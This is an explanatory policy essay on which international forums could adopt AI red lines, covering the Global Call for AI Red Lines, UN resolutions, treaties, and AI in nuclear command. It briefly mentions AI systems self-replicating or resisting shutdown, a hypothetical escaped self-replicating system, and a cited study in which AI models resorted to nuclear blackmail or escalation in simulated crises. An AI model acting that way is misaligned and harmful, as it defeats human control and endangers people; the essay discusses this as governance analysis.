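# Which International Forum for Which AI Red Line

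## What is an AI red line, and what can an international forum do with one?

An AI red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) that its parties judge too dangerous to permit in any circumstances. Most AI regulation instead sets conditions, such as requiring a developer to test a system before release, label its output, or report accidents. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its ban on public social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct, has the form of a red line but applies only within the Union. The prohibitions that campaigners, scientists and some governments now want would apply worldwide, or at least to every state able to build the most capable systems.

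States make common rules in forums because no world legislature exists to pass them. "Forum" is a loose word that covers treaty bodies, organs of the United Nations (UN), groups of supplier states, summits, and channels between two governments. Forums differ widely in who takes part and what force their decisions have.

### Uses and behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, gives examples of two kinds of red line. A use red line limits what people may do with AI. Examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system may be able or inclined to do. The campaign lists help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, self-replication (a system copying itself without human authorisation)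 and the loss of the ability to shut a system down.

Surveillance can fall under either a use red line or a behaviour red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes both versions. A use red line prohibits the authorities from using AI to surveil the public in the streets, even though the software could do it. A behaviour red line requires that the software itself be unable to do it, so an AI agent would refuse to track the neighbours even if its owner asked it to for security.

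Red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours call for different enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that governments would police uses much as they police other human conduct, with penalties after the fact. Behaviours would also need rules that apply before release, such as design requirements, licensing or certification, because, according to the OECD-hosted post, a fine cannot deter a failure that ends in irreversible loss of human control. The post would therefore require developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross the line, as would IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The post concedes that developers probably cannot supply this proof for many current systems built on large language models. Taken literally, a strict behaviour red line would keep many existing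 products off the market until someone finds a better way to build them, a consequence the post accepts but governments with large AI industries may not.

The campaign's choice to classify weapons and cyberattacks as behaviours is debatable. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is using AI, and a ban could target him, but the Call's wording targets the company that deployed the chatbot.

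For weapons, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more AI help increases a person's ability to make or use a weapon than other sources, such as the internet, would. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating alarming information that a student could find in a library, but it may give a good deal by correcting a beginner's mistakes, even if it discloses no secrets. Researchers can estimate uplift by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary search, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task. The result depends on who the volunteers are. Russell and his co-authors find the same problem with a ban on "advising on" weapons of mass destruction, since what counts as effective advice varies with the user's intent and background knowledge. A ban on uplift therefore needs a threshold and a body with the standing to set it.

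### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the UN's high-level meeting for its eightieth anniversary. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, as well as senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed as individuals. By July 2026 the campaign claimed over 300 individuals and 90 organisations, but the names it features most prominently include no serving head of government. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call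 for 'red lines' on AI* warned at the time of the launch that the signatories faced "an uphill battle turning words into action".

The Call asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines already operational and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". The steps it suggests are much more modest. A group of willing countries would take the idea to the G7, the G20 and BRICS. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would publish a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify. States would endorse a first set at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define a fuller list in Geneva that July. By December, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers would launch negotiations themselves. Even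 if every step had worked, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of the year, and rules in force would still have been a long way off.

The campaign also declines to endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It held six workshops in its first six months and reports that the same six concerns came up at each: weapons uplift, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That list leaves out nuclear command and mass surveillance, which are both among the campaign's examples.

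### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments had adopted nothing like what the campaign asked for. The Delhi summit led to a New Delhi Declaration, which *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) treats as a sign of growing international engagement. The campaign's progress summary from that summer mentions a workshop alongside the summit but does not claim that the summit endorsed red lines.

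In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that states should agree international red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories ask companies to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before deployment and to have them independently evaluated. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and verify them. The statement contains no prohibition, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it also sets no technical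 thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Three days later AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which two of the campaign's founding organisations helped to issue, put the number of leaders at more than 27 and urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds "now", implying that none were under way.

The clearest count of opinion came in late November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a Russian-sponsored draft about AI governance that leaves out military uses. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and names the United States and the European Union among the objectors.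 According to the Russian account, Western delegations disliked the draft's language on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The vote reflects an older dispute. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some governments had suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, as with nuclear non-proliferation. She now sees more agreement that safety needs discussing. The United States remains harder to persuade. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while China's representative at the Security Council in September called for limits and close cooperation.

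### What each kind of forum can produce

**A treaty** binds only the states that ratify it. Diplomats negotiate a text, governments sign it, and each then ratifies it under its own constitution. The treaty takes effect once an agreed number have ratified. It affects companies indirectly, through the laws it requires each party to pass. If a party breaks the treaty, the others may protest, suspend their own obligations in serious cases, or use whatever procedures the text provides, which vary widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none and lets a party that suspects another of a breach complain to the Security Council. The campaign cites both as precedents, along with the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The largest military powers refused to join the last two, so they are not bound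 by them.

**A consensus final document** is a statement that the parties to a treaty try to agree on when they meet to review it. Under the consensus rule, one objecting party can block it, as Russia did at the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The document is a political commitment that ordinarily adds no legal duty, so a state that ignores it faces little more than criticism at the next meeting. It is useful mostly for recording how the parties interpret the treaty. Once they have all agreed that the treaty covers a new technology, a government will struggle to argue later that it does not.

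**A General Assembly resolution** is only a recommendation, except on the UN's internal business, so breaching it has no legal consequence. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and a resolution needs a simple majority, or two thirds on important questions such as peace and security. A resolution can still start treaty negotiations. One adopted in 2016 convened the talks that produced the nuclear prohibition treaty a year later, over the objections of nuclear-armed states.

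**A binding Security Council resolution** has the widest reach. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, the Council can impose duties on every UN member, including those that had no say. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a breach, the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the permanent members can use their veto to shield themselves and their allies. The Council mostly acts on particular crises, but it came close to legislating in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. So far the Council has only debated AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that at a debate on 24 November,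 Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, but his speech created no obligations.

**A control list** comes from an export-control regime, an informal group of supplier states such as the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. Members agree by consensus which goods and technology are sensitive, and each then requires a licence to export them. The agreement is only political, and a member that licenses too freely faces complaints from its partners. But an exporter that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence under national law.

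**A joint statement by leaders** is a political commitment by the governments that make it, and it takes effect as soon as they agree on the wording. The versions they publish can still differ. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, and the White House's text refers to "Super Intelligence" where Beijing's refers to AI. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, so other governments and the next administration have very little to hold either side to. A government that breaks such a promise loses trust and may face retaliation.

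**A company pledge** binds the company that makes it, usually only through conscience and reputation, though a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The company adopts it alone or alongside others, as leading developers did at the Seoul summit of 2024, and can rewrite it later. AI Safety Connect complains that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The advantage of pledges over everything above is that they already address behaviours, in technical terms, at the firms that build the systems.

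### One agreement, several bodies

The campaign refers to a single international agreement and describes a future treaty with a list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body to oversee both. Its individual examples, however, call for different approaches.

| Example | What the Call's wording would forbid | Who would have to comply | Where states already take up the subject |
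|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Nuclear-armed states | Talks among the nuclear powers |
| Autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Armed forces everywhere | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; General Assembly |
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for it, or for social scoring | Governments and their contractors | UNESCO; Human Rights Council |
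| Weapons uplift | Deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | AI developers | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | AI developers | UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation | AI developers | No treaty body |
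| Loss of shutdown | Developing systems that nobody can stop at once if control is lost | AI developers | No treaty body |

A handful of governments could settle the first row among themselves, and most states would have nothing to change. The last two rows concern a small number of companies in very few countries, and no existing treaty covers them. Even the sponsors of September's joint statement disagree over where to take it. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because they are more focused. It is still unclear which body could adopt each prohibition with the right states taking part,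 and whether separate agreements could achieve what the campaign expects of one.

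## How can a forum be matched to a prohibition?

The French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call, has put this question on its research agenda. It asks whether campaigners for a given red line should prioritise a Security Council resolution, a General Assembly resolution, a G7 agreement, or a summit deal between two governments or within a willing coalition. It gives a reason for only one option, the summit deal, which it says would be quickest, and leaves the answer to future research.

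In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) try to identify a suitable forum for governing AI in nuclear weapon systems. They regard a dedicated new forum as unrealistic because the nuclear-armed states distrust one another and are at very different stages in their use of military AI. They also find gaps in the existing forums. Meetings of the P5 (the five permanent members of the Security Council) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both leave out some nuclear-armed states, and the talks on autonomous weapons are limited to the scope of the convention that hosts them. The researchers advise beginning in looser settings, such as the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, and taking the results to the P5 or a UN body later.

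### Why fit should matter

A red line restrains particular actors, even when its wording addresses the whole world. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would restrain the nine nuclear-armed governments, and a ban on self-replicating systems would restrain a few companies and the states with legal power over them. Forums also differ in who belongs, what subjects they may take up, how they reach decisions, what expertise they can call on, whether they can carry out inspections, and how fast they move, usually for historical reasons unrelated to AI.

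The argument also assumes that a prohibition works only if those who could break it are members of the forum and the other members can check on them. If so, different red lines suit different forums, because different people could break them. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion about global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach every country whether or not it helped pay for them. He wrote in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that there are "no off-the-shelf cures" for the shortage of such goods, because each presents governments with different incentives.

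The word "only" makes the premise too strong, because a member with no wish to cross the line may comply without inspection, and a treaty can put pressure on states outside it. But the premise holds for rules that someone has a reason to break, including many AI red lines, since crossing them could bring a military or commercial lead.

A more damaging challenge is that nobody could check compliance, whichever forum is chosen. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on coordination failures, treaties limiting AI development cannot work because no world authority can enforce them and verification is impossible. If so, finding the right forum for limits on what developers build would be pointless. The claim is much less convincing for red lines on use, since a city's residents can often see surveillance cameras. Even for limits on developers, the obstacle may be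 consent more than technology. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government can change its mind about access, although nothing suggests that China is about to.

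### Six tests

Readers can apply the argument by asking six questions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, applies similar questions to past security agreements, including how each is governed and whether any state was suspected of breaking it.

1. Whom must the rule bind? The answer is a list of everyone able to cross the line, whether or not they seem likely to. They may be governments, armed forces, companies or individuals. For companies, the list must include the states with legal power over them, because companies cannot ordinarily join treaties. The list also needs a date, since it will grow as the technology becomes cheaper.

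2. Who is a member? The forum's membership can be wrong in two ways. It may lack an actor that matters, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases lacked the United States, and Barrett expected the protocol to achieve little partly for that reason. It may also include many states with nothing to restrain, each of which could have a veto. Members can sometimes recruit the missing actors. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, parties restricted trade with states that stayed out, and from 1990 they paid developing countries the extra cost of complying.

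3. How does the forum decide? Under a consensus rule, everyone the rule restrains has accepted it, but a single objector can stop it. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that on AI the UN's consensus process could sink to the lowest common denominator. A majority can outvote the objector, who may then ignore the result. The default matters too. States normally opt in to a treaty by ratifying it, but regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) bind every member that does not explicitly reject them.

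4. Does the mandate cover the matter? When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the International Health Regulations required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China belonged to the right body and still broke no legal duty by keeping the outbreak secret. A mandate also determines which experts a forum has on hand. Arms control diplomats know how to define a weapon, but few of them have ever evaluated a language model.

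5. How could others check compliance? The answer depends on what traces a breach would leave, who could see them, and what would happen next. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that states pay little for breaking international rules on AI and proposes a continuous assessment of each country's compliance, so that violations would damage its reputation. The paper offers two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization's reviews of trade policy. They are very different. The agency's inspectors measure nuclear material on site, whereas in a trade review governments question one another about their policies and no penalty follows.

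6. How long would adoption take? The clock should run from the first serious proposal until the actors in question have a duty to comply, which may be years after the signing ceremony. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. That was fast, yet it did not take effect until 1989. Governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect in 1997.

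The answers should not be added up into a score, because a forum's speed and expertise hardly matter if the main actor is missing and will not join. A narrow mandate is a smaller defect, because members who agree on the substance can usually amend it or write a protocol. A missing member matters more when a single breach would do more harm to everyone else.

### Weakest links

In a weakest-link problem, the outcome for everyone depends on whoever contributes least. Barrett's clearest example is eradicating a disease. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to the others. He puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released anywhere would endanger people everywhere. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the others. He expects them to spend more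 on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

Other problems depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's later book of the same name, gives the example of climate change, which the world could limit without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. The book's table of contents lists "weakest links" separately from "mutual restraint", the problem of agreeing what states ought not to do. Every red line calls for mutual restraint, but only some are also weakest-link problems.

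A ban on self-replicating AI would be a weakest-link problem if one uncontrolled release could spread across the world's computers. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be one too, because an attacker needs only one model that will provide that help. But a government that gives up mass surveillance protects its own residents at once, whatever its neighbours do, so a ban with 120 parties would do a lot of good even if the worst offenders refused to join. Autonomous weapons seem to fall in between. If one army refused to give them up, the others' restraint would still be useful, but its rivals would come under pressure to do the same.

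Barrett doubts that a treaty is always the right instrument for weakest-link goods, because success requires universal participation and a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join. The smallpox campaign shows how hard universal participation is to achieve even when the benefits far exceed the costs. Barrett cites estimates that eradication cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1. The campaign still nearly failed, and governments gave very little beyond the roughly one-third of the money that WHO members were required to pay.

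The smallpox campaign also had an advantage that an AI red line may lack. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. A limit on AI may create the opposite incentive, since a developer whose rivals have all stopped at the line could gain more by crossing it than it would if they had crossed it too.

### The arithmetic of one defector

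Suppose, for illustration, that each actor able to cross a line complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With n actors, the chance that nobody crosses it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.90 for two actors, 0.63 for nine (the number of nuclear-armed states) and 0.08 for fifty.

| Actors able to break the rule | Chance that nobody does, if they decide independently | Range of possible chances if their decisions are linked | Reliability each would need for a 0.90 chance, if independent |
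|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.988 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.998 |

The calculation depends on how many actors are able to break the rule, which may exceed the number of forum members. If two governments make a pact while seven others remain able to break the rule, the second row of the table still applies, not the first. The pact at best makes the two more reliable, and the other seven still count, probably with a lower probability of complying because they promised nothing. A small forum gets the benefit of small numbers only if few actors are able to break the rule.

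The third column shows how much the result depends on the independence assumption. If all fifty actors respond to the same pressures and therefore comply or break the rule together, the chance that nobody breaks it is 0.95, the same as for one actor. A race between rivals can produce this pattern, since each holds back while the others do. The rule is then more likely to hold than the simple product implies, but its failure is much worse because everyone defects at once. If instead one actor's restraint makes a breach more profitable for another, breaches are less likely to coincide, and the chance that nobody defects falls below the product.

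The equal probabilities are unrealistic too. Adding a state that has no means of crossing the line does not lower the result, since it is certain to comply. Adding one that is as likely as not to cross it caps the result at 0.5, however reliable the rest are. The model also doesn't specify a time period. If each actor has a 0.95 chance of complying for a year, two actors have only a 0.36 chance of getting through ten years without a breach. A breach also need not lead to catastrophe. If one breach in ten did, fifty actors would have about a 0.78 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

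The reliability of each actor also depends on the forum, particularly on whether the others can punish a breach. A threat to punish deters only if it is severe and if those making it would be better off carrying it out. Barrett's example is the pollution of the Great Lakes. The United States and Canada can each threaten to stop cleaning up if the other does, and each will believe the threat because neither wants to clean up alone. With many countries the threat is less credible, since stopping would hurt the remaining cooperators more than it would help them. For example, the other parties to the Kyoto Protocol went ahead even after the United States declined to join. This suggests that a reliability of 0.95 is harder to sustain among fifty actors than between two, which would make the last row of the table optimistic.

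Retaliation in kind will not suit every AI red line, even between two states. If one power handed launch decisions to a machine, its rival might credibly threaten to do the same. But nobody would answer the release of an uncontrollable self-replicating system by releasing another. A forum for that kind of rule needs another penalty, such as restrictions on trade or chip supplies.

### Legitimacy, power and time

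Matching by capability tends to favour small forums, which leave most of the world out of writing the rule. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it can confine cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods had already reported in 2006 that critics often questioned the legitimacy of the Security Council's decisions because of its unequal voting structure. Its experts also found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations over global public goods, and so had to accept an agenda set by others.

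One reply is that a small group that restricts only itself takes nothing from anyone else. Economists call actors a "privileged group" if they have enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do, and Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers might be such a group for AI safety. They also warn that these powers might set standards mainly to suit themselves and preserve their technological lead. The reply therefore works better for a promise about launch decisions than for export controls, which restrict what other countries can buy.

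States may object even to other states' promises of self-restraint. Su and colleagues report that the United States omitted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI after officials from states without such weapons questioned it. Those officials said privately that a promise to keep humans in charge might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. A small forum can reduce this problem by consulting outsiders before it settles the text. If it only asked the General Assembly to endorse a finished text, outsiders would have little influence over the content.

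Another objection is that governments choose forums to suit their interests and care little about fit, which political scientists call forum shopping. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home, and they do not expect better-designed summits to change this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds "no path" at present to the most ambitious international arrangements. It recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic governance and rely on private governance bodies, which can work across borders more easily than governments can.

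This is a good account of what states do. The matching argument does not predict otherwise, because it concerns which rules would hold if states adopted them. The tests also take interests into account directly, because a forum's most important member is a member in name only if it refuses to use the forum. For some red lines, no forum may be suitable for now. But the great powers' interests differ from one prohibition to another. The understanding on human control that the US Treasury Secretary reported in November came while Washington was still opposing global regulation of AI. These differences are a reason to sort the red lines and try the easier ones first.

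The last objection is urgency. If dangerous systems may arrive before diplomats finish their work, campaigners might do better to use whichever forum can act now. The French Center for AI Safety's remark about speed supports this view. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that consensus-based talks are too slow for an emergency. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when governments have less time to decide and vetoes weaken, and they warn that the opportunity would soon pass.

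Wilkinson and colleagues' historical cases suggest that crises mostly activate existing institutions and seldom create new ones that work. They credit the successful response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to institutions that were already in place. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO had no means of enforcement, and governments built little that lasted despite the scale of the emergency. Preparation can speed up agreement. An American draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments could agree on it. When they did agree, in 2016, they adopted it relatively quickly as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft AI agreements in the same way, in separable parts and with red lines agreed in advance. They also value slow multilateral talks because these provide a common language.

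A quick agreement in an ill-suited forum can be a useful stopgap, as long as governments do not treat it as the final rule. A draft prepared for use after a crisis needs a forum ready to adopt it, and some red lines are much closer to having one than others. A disaster involving a biological weapon would fall under a convention that already has members, meetings and a mandate. But if a self-replicating AI system escaped its developers, governments would have to decide who should meet before they could discuss what to forbid.

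## Can the nuclear powers agree among themselves to keep AI out of launch decisions?

Only nine states would have to agree to a ban on letting machines decide to use nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of them have publicly accepted the principle, but in different words, and Russia has held back. The P5, the group in which the great powers discuss nuclear doctrine, leaves out four of the nine.

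### Where AI enters the chain of command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems a state uses to watch for an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The process begins with early warning, in which satellites look for the heat of missile engines and radars track approaching missiles. Analysts combine these signals with intelligence reports into a single picture, a step called data fusion. Advisers then tell the leader whether an attack seems to be under way and what the options are. If the leader orders a launch, staff authenticate the order and crews carry it out.

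AI could enter at any of these points. A model could classify a flash as a missile or a fire, weigh conflicting reports, predict an enemy's next move, or rank possible strikes. At the extreme, a machine could have the authority to launch without anyone's approval. According to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, no nuclear power has given a machine that authority. The site reports that the United States uses neural networks for tasks related to its arsenal, such as defending nuclear facilities against cyberattack, modelling conflicts and planning logistics.

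Most proposals ask for a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve any launch. This prevents a machine from launching by itself, but it does little to prevent a person from approving a launch because a machine advised it. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. By the time staff have passed on the warning, a leader may have only a few minutes to decide and no way to examine the data or the software's reasoning. People in that position tend to accept the machine's answer, which is called automation bias.

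On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov could overrule the system because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from it. An officer who receives one confident assessment from a machine that has already merged every source has fewer independent reasons to doubt it.

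Simple arithmetic supports Petrov's caution. A warning system might never miss a real attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If real attacks come on one day in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will still be false. An officer who hears that the system is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 may believe every alarm. Better software could help. If it cut false alarms to one day in a million, an alarm would be as likely to be true as false. But no one could confirm the improvement against real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

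Software that only recommends options is also risky. Pravda.Ru cites research from King's College London in which advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. These simulations are weak evidence of how a purpose-built adviser would behave under military supervision. However, a ban on machine launch authority would still allow such an adviser.

### From national pledges to the Biden-Xi statement

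The three Western nuclear powers made their pledges in 2022. Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI. The United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop. In a paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that summer, the two countries and France promised human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

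Early warning and staff advice inform the leader's decision, so the word "informing" in that formula, read strictly, requires a person to control the analysis as well as the order. However, the promise doesn't define control, so a government could claim that an officer who accepts a model's assessment with one click has controlled the analysis.

In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrower than the Western formula because it covers the decision but not what informs it. The two governments published it in their accounts of the meeting, without definitions or a follow-up procedure,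 and Biden left office nine weeks later.

The unwritten understanding that the US Treasury Secretary reported in November 2026 seems to go further, because it concerns military decisions in general. The dialogue on superintelligence that the two governments announced in September is about a different problem.

The obvious place to turn these separate statements into one is the P5 process, a series of consultations that began in 2009. Its best-known result is a joint statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Pravda.Ru credits the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, with a report that the five are now holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks, without the non-nuclear states. This second-hand account reveals little about the content of the talks. According to Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia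 negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, Russia had still not publicly endorsed the Chinese-American position by mid-November 2026, so the five had evidently not published a joint pledge on human control by then.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Russia had an opportunity to endorse it at the next APEC summit that China hosted. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials from the three countries had spent weeks preparing a possible meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which summarises the story, gives AI in nuclear command as the main focus of the talks. The officials were discussing rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use. Moscow was wary of formal restrictions because they could limit its military freedom of action.

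Diário de Notícias reports that the officials were also considering measures including advance notice of missile launches and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. The Ukrainian outlet Glavnoe, retelling the same story, quotes a source who called a pledge on human control a "simple result", since it would largely match what the parties had already said.

Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November but did not adopt that pledge. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The leaders committed to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and objected to international courts overriding the immunity of state officials. In the last point, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear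 risks and preventing proliferation.

The three governments set no date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but that involves only two of the three governments and commits neither to anything specific.

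The earlier reports may still have described the preparations accurately, since the sentence on nuclear war that they also predicted did appear. None of the accounts explains why the sentence on AI was left out. The most likely reason is Russia's reported caution, although the text was short and omitted nearly everything else under discussion too. If negotiators could not get a pledge with no apparent downside into a non-binding declaration, either it had a downside for one of the countries or none of them cared enough to insist. The three countries could return to the subject in the promised dialogue, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would keep coordinating at working level.

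### The General Assembly's attempt

Mexico had meanwhile taken the subject to the whole UN membership by introducing a draft resolution in October 2025 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the draft's purpose as ensuring human control over nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as Resolution 80/23.

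The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. The preamble lists false outputs, intrusion, automation bias and shorter decision times among its reasons.

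According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for the resolution and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. As RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) points out, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

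France, Britain and the United States voted no, even though the preamble takes note of French and British policy on human control and of the American pledge with China. Pravda.Ru says the nuclear-armed states refused because the resolution's vague language could restrict military development. Giving all of them the same reason probably oversimplifies, but the resolution does go much further than their own promises. Its "control and oversight" covers NC3 as a whole, including sensors, communications and software that have no part in the decision to launch.

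France, Britain and the United States also prefer other venues. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement by the three countries on the committee's nuclear resolutions, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate told the committee that "the obstacle to nuclear disarmament today is not a shortage of conferences" and blamed China and Russia for refusing meaningful arms control.

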